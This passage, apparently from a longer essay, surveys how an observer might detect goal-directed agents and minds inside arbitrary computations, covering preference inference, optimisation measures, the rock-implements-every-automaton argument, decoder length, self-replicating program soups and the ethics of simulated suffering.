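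Limits such as a lack of memory can change which behaviour is rational. For example, suppose a driver has to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always exits, he takes the first one, and if he never exits, he misses both. If he tosses a coin to decide at each exit, he succeeds a quarter of the time, which is the best he can do. So a program without memory may have to act randomly to do as well as possible.

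Even an ideal agent's beliefs aren't easy to infer from its actions. McGregor and colleagues describe an agent that has a 90% chance of succeeding at its first step. If it succeeds, it enters environment X, where action A would bring another success. If it fails, it enters environment Y, where only action B brings success. The agent can't tell X from Y. It needs to succeed only once, so its choice matters only in Y, and it should always choose B. Someone who watched only the second step might conclude that the agent believes it is in Y, although X is nine times as likely.

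### Goals and errors of reasoning

Real agents make mistakes, and an observer who allows for mistakes can interpret their behaviour in even more ways. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied this problem for people, but it also applies to programs. They split an agent into a *reward function* $R$, which represents what it wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer knows the policy $\pi$ and looks for a pair $(p, R)$ such that $p(R)=\pi$.

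Suppose a mouse runs towards cheese, except when a red light is on, when it runs away from the cheese. A natural reading is that the mouse wants cheese but the light confuses it. Armstrong and Mindermann give three other pairs that fit any policy:

| Planner | Reward function | The mouse on this reading |
|---|---|---|
| always produces $\pi$, whatever the reward | zero everywhere | wants nothing and simply behaves this way |
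| takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action in $\pi$, 0 for any other | wants to do exactly what it does |
| takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action in $\pi$, 0 for any other | hates everything it does and always chooses the worst option |

A preference for simplicity does not exclude the three pairs in the table. Running a pair's planner on its reward function produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each pair in the table consists of the policy plus a few lines of code, so its complexity is within a small constant of that of the simplest possible pair. The proof assumes a reference machine on which operations such as "find the maximum" and "change the sign" have short programs.

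They also show that if $(p,R)$ fits, then a pair with the opposite reward, $-R$, and a planner that changes the sign of any reward before using it fits equally well. On this reading, the mouse wants to avoid cheese but is bad at it, and succeeds only when the light is on. The extra sign changes take just a few bits, so neither reading is much simpler than the other.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the natural reading is more complex than the three in the table, although they don't prove it. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers influenced what they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's goals and biases has to include the size of each such effect. It also has to take a position on which choices are rational, which people disagree about and the behaviour doesn't settle.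 *Preferences and biases, the information argument* argues that biases and preferences together contain more information than behaviour does. You therefore need *normative assumptions* about what counts as a plausible goal or a mistake, and observation alone can't supply them.

One objection is that the same argument would make Occam's razor useless in physics, where we can also reverse two parts of a theory so that the changes cancel out. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* answers that choosing between physical theories with identical predictions makes no practical difference, but choosing between preferences does, because someone may act on them. An observer who wants to help the mouse would give it cheese on one reading and take the cheese away on the other. For this reason, *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* distinguishes the intentional stance, which we take to predict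 behaviour, from a "preference stance", which we take to find out what someone wants.

This distinction limits what the result means for recognition. The mouse that wants cheese and the mouse that wants to avoid it are both agents, so an observer who only wants to find agents could ignore the difference. But the first pair in the table describes a device, not an agent, and it is about as simple as any pair that describes an agent. Orseau and colleagues get clearer verdicts because they fix the planner in advance and penalise only the complexity of the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a normative assumption.

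### How strongly behaviour is directed

Other measures give a degree of goal-directedness instead of a yes-or-no answer. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed one in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). You rank all possible outcomes by the agent's preference, then find what fraction are at least as good as the one that happened. The amount of optimisation, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of one over this fraction. For example, if the agent gets the second-best of eight outcomes, the fraction is 2/8, so the agent has achieved two bits of optimisation.

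Yudkowsky also mentions comparing a plan with all other possible plans. Vanessa Kosoy's *goal-directed intelligence* is a measure of this type. It is based on the probability that a random policy does at least as well as the one being measured, where simple policies are more likely to be drawn than complex ones.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead ask how much a goal helps to predict behaviour. They call their measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). For a given goal, they consider a family of policies that range from random to perfectly rational. Each is as random as possible for the level of success it achieves. MEG takes the member of this family that best predicts the actual behaviour and compares it with random guessing:

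$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \big(\log \pi_\beta(a_t) - \log \tfrac{1}{n_t}\big)\Big].$$

Here $U$ is the goal, $\beta$ sets the level of rationality, and $n_t$ is the number of actions available at step $t$.

They illustrate it with a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and takes one step. We can use this example for all three measures. The mouse has four simple policies: go towards the cheese, go away from it, always go left, and always go right. For the policy count, the table gives these policies equal probability, although Kosoy's version would favour the shorter ones. All figures are in bits.

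| Mouse | Yudkowsky's measure, on average | Policy count | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.8 | 2 | 0.28 |
| Moves at random | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The random mouse gets half a bit on Yudkowsky's measure because it finds the cheese half the time by luck. The policy count doesn't distinguish the perfect mouse from the 80% one, because in both cases only one of the four policies does at least as well. MEG gives the mouse that avoids cheese the highest score, because its behaviour is as predictable from the goal as the perfect mouse's. MacDermott and colleagues note that you could give such a policy a negative score.

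Yudkowsky's measure depends on what would have happened without the agent. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a commenter imagined two buttons, one that makes the world perfect and one that delivers a taco. Pressing the first counts as far more optimisation, although both are equally easy to press. Another commenter objected that if you know exactly how a system works, nothing it does will surprise you, so nothing would count as an optimiser. The reply was that the measure depends on how surprising the outcome would be if there were no optimiser, regardless of what you know.

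A surprising outcome isn't always evidence of an agent. As a reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out, if every optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, a result of ten bits is evidence against an optimiser. We need to compare how likely the result is with and without an agent, as Orseau and colleagues do. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) make a similar comparison. They generate policies by a more and a less goal-directed method, and take the ratio of the two methods' probabilities of producing the policy in question.

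MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a small grid world with a cliff, a goal square and a wind that sometimes pushes the agent off course. When they replaced more and more of the best policy's moves with random ones, the score fell towards zero, as it should. Enlarging the goal from one square to four also lowered the best policy's score for that goal, because more policies do well at an easy task, so success is weaker evidence of a goal. But the score stayed high if they let an algorithm search for the goal that best explained the behaviour. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so the narrower goal of reaching just those squares predicted its moves better.

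The score also depends on which goals you consider. A mouse that always goes left gets zero bits for the goal of finding cheese, but one bit if the goal can be a position. If goals can refer to the actions themselves, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving actions out of the goals, and mention that one could penalise complex goals instead. They describe MEG as a measure of the evidence for goal-directedness, so a low score may only mean that nobody considered the right goal.

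### Thermostats

None of these measures is a test of intelligence. Suppose a thermostat decides once a minute whether to heat, and always makes the right choice for keeping the room near its setting. Each decision has two options and adds one bit to the thermostat's MEG, which reaches 525,600 bits in a year. A program that finds the single best move at every turn of a 40-move chess game, with 30 legal moves each time, gets only about 196 bits. The thermostat scores higher because it makes so many decisions, although each one is trivial.

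Dividing by the number of decisions would help, but a perfect thermostat would still get the highest possible score for a two-way choice. This is because MEG compares the thermostat's behaviour only with random guessing, and not with a simple mechanical rule that might predict it equally well. Yudkowsky adds this second comparison. If a coin always comes up heads, you gain nothing by saying that it wants to. The intentional stance is justified only if it improves your predictions by more than it adds to your description, and if no description without goals is better. A thermostat meets the first condition and, at best, barely meets the second.

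McGregor and colleagues report that philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether thermostats are agents. They argue that a theory should explain in what sense even a thermostat behaves like one. This disagreement may not matter much to someone searching for intelligent programs, because a thermostat is not intelligent even if it counts as an agent. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", and a thermostat would do badly in almost any environment other than its own. Conversely, a very general predictor may be intelligent on some definitions without pursuing anything in the world.

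### Is goal-directedness objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness "cannot claim to be an objective measure". In their view, the score only shows how well a certain model fits a system, and someone has to choose the model. They support this with variations on the mouse:

- If there is no cheese in the grid, every path is equally good, and a mouse that wanders at random looks the same as one that is searching.
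- If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, all its choices lead to the same result. Whether it counts as pursuing the black hole depends on which differences between the paths the model includes.
- If there are two mice, each may act on what it expects the other to do. A model with a single agent leaves this out, and models that include it quickly become too large to compute.
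- Even an ordinary mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just food, and it may want it now or later. Its behaviour in one grid fits all of these goals.

The case without cheese seems the least troubling. MEG gives every mouse a score of zero there, which is reasonable if the score measures evidence. An observer who can rerun the program could learn more by putting cheese in the grid. Replacing the cheese with bread would show whether the mouse wants cheese in particular. An infinitely fast computer could also handle models with two mice, provided the models are finite. The black hole is a better example of a problem, because the observer can't learn from any amount of testing which differences between outcomes to include in the goal.

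Rajcic and Søgaard also question whether we could find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that the same goal can take so many internal forms that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable. But this is one experiment with very simple networks, and they accept that the kind of classifier they used might explain the failure. It is also weak evidence about behaviour, since an observer could presumably tell the two groups apart by running the networks on examples from both tasks.

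On the opposing view, which goes back to Dennett, observers can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but not how well it works. If "it wants to win at Go" predicts thousands of good moves that no equally short mechanical description predicts, there is a real pattern in the behaviour. People may disagree about whether the program wants to win or just wants to surround territory, while agreeing that either goal predicts its moves much better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard don't entirely reject this view. They accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if the people using them make their assumptions clear.

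The thought experiment is a hard case for the predictive view because the observer can predict the program's every move perfectly by running a copy of it. Treating the program as an agent can't improve those predictions. Yudkowsky accepts that a powerful enough mind might likewise not need the intentional stance for people, because it could model our brains like the moving parts of a machine.

A planner and a goal can still describe a program's behaviour in far fewer bits than the program itself. Suppose a program is a million bits long, and a planner and a goal that total 5,000 bits reproduce everything it does. Another reference machine would give a different figure, but unless the machines differ enormously, the description would still be far shorter than the program. This supports the idea that the pattern is real, since the saving hardly depends on the choice of machine. It doesn't show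 which goal the program has, because the opposite goal with a reversed planner would save almost as many bits.

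## Finding a mind inside a computation with no marked inputs or outputs

To judge whether a goal explains a program's actions, the observer must know which bits represent those actions. Most random programs have no such bits marked, and no way to receive questions or return answers. If one of them simulates a world with thinkers in it, the observer has to find the thinkers in the raw states of the computation, which is the difficulty Hanson raised in 1996.

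Conway's Game of Life is a useful example because its rules are simple. It runs on an infinite grid of square cells, each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A *block*, a square of four live cells, never changes. A *glider*, a pattern of five live cells, moves one cell diagonally every four steps. People have built working computers out of such patterns, so a large enough pattern could run any program, including a simulation of a brain.

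A forum question, *How to tell if intelligent life has evolved*, describes a civilisation that uses a "magic" computer to run an enormous Game of Life from a random state. Its scientists see only blinking dots. They know the rules and can predict every dot without mentioning intelligence, so a sceptic in the question's imaginary debate says that intelligence explains nothing here. The reply is that statistical mechanics also adds nothing for someone who tracks every particle of a gas, but it makes some predictions possible with much less computation. An infinitely fast computer doesn't need that saving, so the case for a thinker among the dots, like the case for a goal, has to be that assuming one gives a shorter description of what happens.

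### The decoder problem

Suppose an observer claims that part of a Game of Life run is somebody thinking about chess. The observer needs a *decoder*, a mapping that reads the computation's states as thoughts, perceptions or actions. This leads to a problem:

1. A run of a program is a series of states, and no state carries a label that makes it a thought.
2. Anyone who finds a thinker in the run therefore relies on a decoder.
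3. If the run never repeats a state, some decoder turns it into any other series of states of the same length.
4. If every decoder is acceptable, every run of this kind contains every thinker.
5. So the question whether a run contains a thinker has a definite answer only if some decoders are unacceptable.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) explains the proof using a rock from 12:00 to 12:07 and a machine that alternates between states A and B. Radiation from the surroundings keeps changing the rock, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. We can therefore label its states during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "A", and those during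 the other minutes "B". The rock then goes through the series ABABABA, as the machine does. John Searle similarly claimed that his wall implements the WordStar word processor under some interpretation.

A single glider on an empty grid can serve as the rock. It never returns to an earlier position, so we can pair its first position with the first state of a simulated brain, its second with the second, and so on.

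### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers objects that a machine's rule also covers situations that don't come up. If the rule includes a step from C to D, it must be true that the rock *would* go from C to D if it were ever in C. He also objects that the rock's steps aren't reliable, since a slightly different environment would have sent it into other states. The second objection doesn't apply to the glider, because nothing outside the program can disturb it.

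The first requirement can also be met. Chalmers shows that any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input. A clock is a part that reliably goes through a series of different states, and a dial is a part that stays wherever it is set. In the Game of Life, a glider can be the clock and the position of a block behind it can be the dial. With the dial at 1, the glider's positions stand for the brain states that actually occur. With the dial at 2, 3 and so on, they stand for series of the remaining states. If someone had moved the block to position 2, the glider's flight would have stood for one of those other series, with every step correct.

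Inputs make this trick harder but not impossible. A machine that has a dial and keeps a record of all its inputs implements every automaton that gives the same outputs. Chalmers's example is a machine that always prints zero. With these additions, it also implements a machine that tests whether each input is prime, ignores the result and prints zero.

He concludes that these automata are the wrong model for a mind because their states have no parts. A brain's state is made up of the states of billions of neurons that affect one another. He therefore requires that each part of the model correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and that these regions affect one another as the model specifies, whatever combination of states they are in.

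Suppose a model has 100 parts that can each be on or off, giving it $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, complete states. If the decoder can label each complete state separately, it has about $10^{30}$ free choices, enough to fit almost anything. If it must label each part separately, and the region representing each part has only two physical states, it has only 200 labels to assign, and these must give the right result for all $10^{30}$ combinations. The lone glider fails because it has no separate parts to stand for the neurons. A Game of Life computer that stores each neuron in its own region could pass. The observer can check this on the genie's computer by changing the cells for one neuron, running the world again, and seeing whether the other neurons respond as they should.

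Chalmers admits that some false implementations remain. Suppose every region keeps a complete record of all the regions' contents at the previous step. Each region then has so many possible states that the decoder again has a free choice for every combination. With three regions, the records triple in length at every step, and after 100 steps they are about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times as long. Chalmers is reassured that no physically possible system is likely to grow like this. But the genie's computer has infinite memory, so the search would run such programs. Chalmers suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each type of step, but leaves the details open.

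Others doubt that unrealised possibilities should matter at all. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues only that every open physical system goes through the same steps as a given program on one given input, for a limited time. If this is enough for experience, he says, then no computational account can explain feelings. Chalmers mentions a related argument by Tim Maudlin. If you cut a connection in an inactive part of the system, the system can no longer respond correctly to some inputs it isn't receiving, but it is hard to believe that its experience has changed.

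That may be a serious problem for theories of consciousness. Intelligence is different, since it includes the ability to cope with situations that didn't arise but could have. A recording of a chess champion's moves isn't a chess player, because it would make the same moves against any opponent.

### Who does the work

Scott Aaronson has another objection, which doesn't need a theory of causes. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), he points out that to play chess with a waterfall, you would have to translate the position on the board into an initial state of the water, then translate the final state back into a good move. He conjectures that any program that does this could play equally well, in a similar amount of time and memory, without the waterfall. If so, the chess moves are computed by the translation program and not by the waterfall.

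Complexity theorists already use translations of this kind. They call a problem complete for a class if a translator could use a solver for it to solve every other problem in the class. For problems that a computer can solve reasonably fast, this definition is empty if the translator is also a reasonably fast program, because it can find the answer without the solver. They therefore limit the translator, for example to a very small working memory. Aaronson proposes the same kind of limit for minds, arguing that a claim that two computations are equivalent has content only if the translator is too weak to do either one on its own.

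*Caio Petroncini's Shortform* points to a simpler difference between a rock and a computer chip. The mapping from voltages to bits on a chip is fixed before anyone runs a program, whereas Putnam's mapping for the rock is made afterwards by someone who already knows the computation. This suggests that our observer could test a decoder by choosing it using the first half of a run and then applying it to the second half. The test would expose a decoder that is just a list of pairs, but not one that contains a complete simulation of the brain and uses the glider only to count the steps.

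### Counting the decoder's length

We can turn these objections into a rule by subtracting the decoder's length from whatever the observer claims to have found. Let $m$ be the history of a thinker's states and $x$ the run in which the observer claims to find it. The evidence for the claim is

$$\text{saving} = K(m) - K(m \mid x),$$

where $K(m\mid x)$ is the length of the shortest decoder that produces $m$ from $x$.

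If the thinker's history takes a million bits to describe, a decoder for the lone glider must contain all of them, so it saves nothing. If a Game of Life computer runs the thinker's program, a decoder might need 10,000 bits to specify how the computer stores its data, saving 990,000. The rule also deals with Chalmers's ever-growing records. They only store the past, so the decoder has to contain the rules for how the brain would respond to it.

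The rule works less well when the whole run has a short description. Suppose a 500-bit program generates a Game of Life world, and a 2,000-bit decoder finds a thinker there. Someone without access to the world can describe the same thinker in about 2,500 bits by writing down the program and the decoder. The decoder therefore saves at most about 500 bits, however obvious the thinker is. Many interpreters are longer than that, so using another reference machine could reverse the result.

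This happens because the rule lets a decoder use unlimited computing power to rerun the world. If we add Aaronson's limit and allow the decoder just enough steps to read and translate the states, it can no longer repeat billions of years of evolution. Without the world's states, it would have to contain a full description of the thinker's brain, so the saving from having them is very large. It therefore seems we need to limit both the decoder's length and its running time, even if the observer has an infinitely fast computer.

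Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, has a version of the rule that gives each mind a weight instead of a pass or a fail. He considers a *mind-state* $a$, a snapshot of everything going on in a brain, and the complete record $\varphi$ of all events in a universe. The probability of the mind-state is roughly

$$P(a) \approx g \cdot M(\varphi) \cdot m(a\mid\varphi).$$

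Here $g$ is a constant and $M(\varphi)$ is the universal prior of the record. The last factor is the chance that a random program outputs $a$ given the record. If the shortest decoder is $d$ bits long, this chance is about $2^{-d}$, so every extra bit halves the weight.

Leuenberger applies this to Bostrom's argument that we probably live in a simulation if there are many more simulated people than real ones. Suppose there are 1,000 simulated people for each real one, but the decoder for simulated brains is 20 bits longer. The simulated people's weight relative to the real ones is then $1{,}000/2^{20}$, so the chance of being simulated is only about 0.1 per cent. Nobody has calculated the actual decoder lengths, and Leuenberger accepts that a practical approximation would require a new field of research.

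### An encrypted brain

A program can contain a mind that is hard to recognise. Some encryption schemes let a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so a program could simulate a brain using encrypted data. To someone without the key, the program's states would look random, even though they encode every step of the brain's activity.

If the encryption adds 20,000 bits to the decoder, including a 256-bit key, that is very little compared with the description of a brain, so a limit on length would still allow the observer to find the mind. Aaronson's test also allows this, as long as decrypting the states takes much less work than simulating the brain. Chalmers's definition is harder to satisfy, because encryption mixes the data together and a neuron may no longer have a region to itself. But he suspects that his requirement of separate regions is too strict, because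 ordinary computers with virtual memory also move data around.

Under Leuenberger's formula, the longer decoder reduces the mind's weight by a factor of $2^{20{,}000}$. He concludes from such differences that if we could build artificial minds on hardware that is extremely hard to decode, we could exploit them without having to consider their interests. Until someone has done the calculation for a particular type of hardware, he says, we should give appropriate rights to artificial minds that run on it.

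The encrypted brain makes this conclusion hard to accept. It responds to every input just as the unencrypted brain would, and for the same reasons. If the unencrypted brain can suffer, it would be strange for a change in data format to make that suffering negligible. Decoder length seems useful for judging how strong the evidence for a mind is, but not how much the mind matters.

If nobody has the key, the genie's computer can try all $2^{256}$ keys and look for one that makes the states orderly. This search takes far more computing than the brain simulation, so it would exceed a limit on the decoder's running time if we counted it as part of the decoder. But we can apply the limit only to the decoder the search finds.

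Even the genie can't decrypt a recording of all the brain's states if someone has combined every bit of it with a fresh coin flip. For any possible history of the same length, exactly one series of coin flips turns the encrypted recording into that history, so the encrypted recording is no better evidence of a particular mind than Putnam's rock. But a running simulation would normally need those coin flips to work out its next state, so they must be somewhere in its memory, where a short decoder can refer to them.

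### The cost of pointing

A short program can run every program by listing them all and running the first for one step, then the first two for another step each, then the first three, and so on. Every program eventually gets as many steps as it needs, so if any program contains a mind, the short program does too.

A programmer could write code that runs every program on a list of all possible programs. This code would contain a mind, but you would still have to find it by specifying which program it is in. Giving that program's place on the list takes about as many bits as writing the program out, just as giving a book's place in the Library of Babel takes about as many as writing out the book. If the mind is only a small part of what the program simulates, you also have to describe where it is in the simulation.

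Yudkowsky makes a similar point about a single universe in *Complexity and Intelligence*. A program that simulates our whole universe might need only about 500 bits, the length of the laws of physics. A program that prints only the Earth needs far more, because it also has to specify which part of the universe to print. He is describing a universe that includes every quantum branch, and he thinks finding the Earth among them takes about as many bits as listing the positions of all its atoms.

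In a random Game of Life grid, a given pattern of $n$ cells occurs at about one position in $2^n$. Finding the nearest copy therefore means searching about $2^n$ positions, and writing down its coordinates takes about $n$ bits, roughly as many as writing down the pattern itself.

Leuenberger seems to say the opposite. He argues that the mind-state of someone who really lived can be described by the laws of physics and a decoder that finds that person. This description is far shorter than the capacity of human memory, which is at least in the petabyte range (a petabyte is $8 \times 10^{15}$ bits). However, he assumes a single deterministic history. In a Game of Life world $10^{30}$ cells wide and $10^{30}$ high that runs for $10^{30}$ steps, an address takes only about 300 bits. Addresses are short in one history of moderate size, but they become as long as a full description when nearly every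 possible pattern exists somewhere. Evolved creatures probably fall in between, since evolution makes them much more common than they would be by chance.

Yudkowsky suspects that a Turing machine with as few as 15 states could contain a vast civilisation. Such a machine takes about 180 bits to specify, so coin flips would produce it with a probability of about $10^{-54}$. If he is right, programs that contain intelligence somewhere may be much more common than programs you could talk to, because they leave you the work of finding the intelligence. Needing more bits to specify a mind doesn't make it more able. A single member of Yudkowsky's civilisation might take more bits to specify than the whole civilisation, but would be much less powerful.

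Sometimes you can use a description instead of an address, such as "the first pattern in this run that copies itself". This is short if you have a short test for copying. "The first intelligent creature in this run" is also short, but it isn't useful until someone has written a test for intelligence.

### Looking for things, then for agents

A test for creatures could start with a test for objects. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, defines an object, which he calls an *entity*, as a pattern in space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. For a pattern $x$, this means calculating

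$$\min_{\pi}\;\log_2\frac{p(x)}{\prod_{b\in\pi}p(x_b)},$$

where $\pi$ is a way of cutting the pattern into parts $x_b$, and $p$ is the probability of a pattern in a world that starts at random. If the result is above zero, the parts belong together however you cut them.

For example, suppose one part is a glider at step 1 and the other is the same glider at step 5, one cell further on. Each has a probability of 1/1,000 at its position, but when the first appears, the second follows half the time. Together they have a probability of 1/2,000, which is 500 times what it would be if they were unrelated, so the cut between them gives about nine bits. If we add a distant cell unrelated to the glider, the cut separating that cell from the rest gives zero. Since we take the lowest value over all cuts, the larger pattern isn't an object.

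Biehl includes time in the pattern because methods that look for objects at each moment separately have trouble keeping track of objects that meet. If two gliders collide and one comes out, these methods can't determine which one it is. Randall Beer had already worked out the boundaries of blocks and gliders and described what a glider can perceive, but he didn't give a general definition that covers every pattern.

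Calculating Biehl's measure is impractical for all but the smallest systems, and he tried it only on very simple ones with two variables. Even a ten-cell pattern can be divided into parts in 115,974 ways. An infinitely fast computer could calculate the measure for any finite region, but the result would be an enormous list, mostly of blocks and gliders. Biehl notes that soap bubbles also meet his definition.

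Biehl then defines actions and perceptions for any set of objects. This would give the search what it has been missing, a way to identify a creature's inputs and outputs without guessing. He leaves the definition of goals for later work. Caspar Oesterheld has proposed a way to infer preferences from physical states, using Bayesian inference in cellular automata, the family of grid worlds that includes the Game of Life. This would fill the gap Biehl leaves, but it has to start from an assumption about how goals shape a physical structure, so whether a mouse loves or hates cheese remains just as ambiguous when the mouse is a pattern in a cellular automaton.

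### Self-replicators in random soups

Researchers have already run random programs to look for something lifelike, if not intelligent. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. The programs ran in a version of BF that lets them read and overwrite their own code, and in which only 10 of the 256 possible bytes are instructions. In each round, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as one program for a limited time, and separated them again. It also changed a small fraction of the bytes at random. The experiment did not reward any particular behaviour.

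To tell when something had happened in the soup, the team subtracted its compressed size, in bits per byte, from the entropy of its individual bytes. This entropy is high if many different bytes are about equally common. Random bytes have about 8 bits of entropy and don't compress, so the difference is about zero. If the soup consists of copies of one program with 64 different bytes, the entropy is 6 bits and the compressed size is almost nothing, so the difference is about 6. A sudden rise therefore suggests that something has filled the soup with copies of itself.

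This happened in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. To check whether self-replicators had been there from the start, the team stopped another 1,000 runs after 128 rounds and found the signal in only three. When they put one hand-written replicator into the soup, it took over within 128 rounds in 22 per cent of runs. With no random changes and a fixed pattern of pairings, about 50 per cent of runs showed the signal after 16,000 rounds. The team concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another.

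The choice of language strongly affects whether replicators appear. In a version of Forth that allows a one-byte replicator, almost every run showed the signal within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, the shortest replicator the team could write is 60 bytes long, and none appeared by itself. A variant that allows a 25-byte replicator also produced none, even after billions of executions.

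*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same Google group, questions the conclusion about interaction. The 2024 signal shows when a replicator has spread, but not when the first one appears. The new paper describes a direct test in which the computer runs a candidate next to random bytes, takes whatever it has written there, runs that next to new random bytes, and repeats this for five generations. The computer repeats the whole process several times and counts how many of the 64 bytes are the same in at least three of the results. A program passes if the count is 48 or more.

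With this test, the team could compare the soup with plain random sampling.

| Method | Programs tested per self-replicator, on average |
|---|---|
| All bytes equally likely | 29 million |
| Soup of interacting programs | 5 million |
| Bytes as common as those the soup writes | 1.7 million |
| Half of the bytes are instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

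The byte 64 helps because a program has to write its copy exactly 64 places further on. The best sampling method needed about a fiftieth as many programs as the soup. It uses much more randomness because it draws every program from scratch, but changing only one byte in 200 at a time, with the same byte frequencies, still required just 1.9 million programs. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) mentions that John Koza had earlier found self-replicating Lisp programs by random search.

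So the soup isn't an especially good way to find replicators, at least in this language, though they need it to spread. Knierim and colleagues also stopped programs from building longer strings by copying shorter ones together. Replicators still appeared but no longer took over, so an observer who relied on the 2024 signal would have missed them.

These experiments are a long way from recognising intelligence. Even with all bytes equally likely, one program in 29 million replicates, which is about as likely as 25 coin flips all landing heads. The direct test works because copying can be defined exactly in a few lines, but it can still wrongly pass a program. For example, a program made of two alternating bytes and a four-byte copying routine keeps 56 of its 64 bytes through the test, yet it shifts by two places each time and would eventually destroy itself. The compression signal would miss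 an intelligent program that makes no copies of itself and would respond to an unintelligent one that does.

### Creatures, pictures and signs of design

*Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (2024) looks for something closer to behaviour in Lenia, a family of worlds like the Game of Life but with continuous values. It describes an automated search for rules under which stable creatures form by themselves. The researchers put obstacles in the creatures' way, both to guide the search and to test its results. The test is demanding because moving patterns found by hand often die when they hit an obstacle. Like the test of changing a neuron, it also shows what a creature would do in other circumstances. But avoiding an obstacle takes only a reflex, and the researchers decide in advance what counts as an obstacle and as survival.

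Other projects replace the human judge with vision-language models, AI systems that match images with text, to pick out simulations that look alive. But these models learned from images made by and for people, so they can only find creatures that look like something we would recognise. They would miss Finney's minds in Tierra, which have no visible outlines. Something can also look alive without being intelligent, as most plants do.

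To find a whole civilisation, the observer could look for its products. *How to tell if intelligent life has evolved* suggests several signs. One is a signal that spreads equally fast in every direction, which might be a piece of technology because information in the Game of Life travels most naturally along rows, columns and diagonals. Another is communication about mathematics. But natural selection can also produce elaborate and useful things, such as eyes, without any intention. The observer could therefore look for things that are good at tasks unrelated to their own survival. A pattern that plays Go extremely well would suggest intelligence somewhere in its history, even if it isn't intelligent itself.

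This last sign seems the most promising, but the observer needs a decoder to see a Go board in the dots, and must count the decoder's length. Some other signs are weaker than they look. For example, a random program that repeats the first twenty primes is very little evidence of a mind, since a few lines of code can print them, although a radio signal that did the same would probably convince us that someone had sent it.

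### Minds that the search would create

If simulated creatures can suffer, a search through all programs would cause suffering on an enormous scale. Clark's plan to copy the Earth from the first ocean onwards would copy every painful death since then. *Complexity and Intelligence* mentions an estimate that $10^{44}$ organisms have lived on Earth. Most of them presumably felt nothing, but Clark wanted to rerun the history from every possible starting point. The creatures would live through every step even though the genie's computer would finish in an instant.

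The worry depends on whether running the right computation is enough to produce experience. Chalmers thinks this is plausible, though not obvious. If Bishop is right that feelings don't come from computation, running a simulated brain gives no special reason to expect them. A programmer who isn't sure has reason to be careful, because so many lives would be at stake.

Screening the programs before running them would be difficult, because no test can decide for every program whether it will ever simulate a creature in pain. This follows from the argument behind Rice's theorem. The programmer could run only programs that are provably harmless, which would mean rejecting some harmless ones, or could set limits on program length and running time that are too low to simulate a brain. But limits strict enough to exclude every mind that could suffer may also exclude the intelligent programs the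 search is for.

The programmer could also watch each run and stop it at the first sign of a mind. This requires the same decoder as the search, and the programmer may stop the run too late to prevent suffering, since animals on Earth could probably suffer long before any of them did mathematics. Stopping the run would also end the lives of any creatures already in it.

Using the minds raises a further problem. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a programmer sends a question to a simulated civilisation and threatens to destroy its universe if the answer is wrong. The civilisation may well be clever enough to answer correctly, but anyone convinced of that also has good reason not to threaten it.
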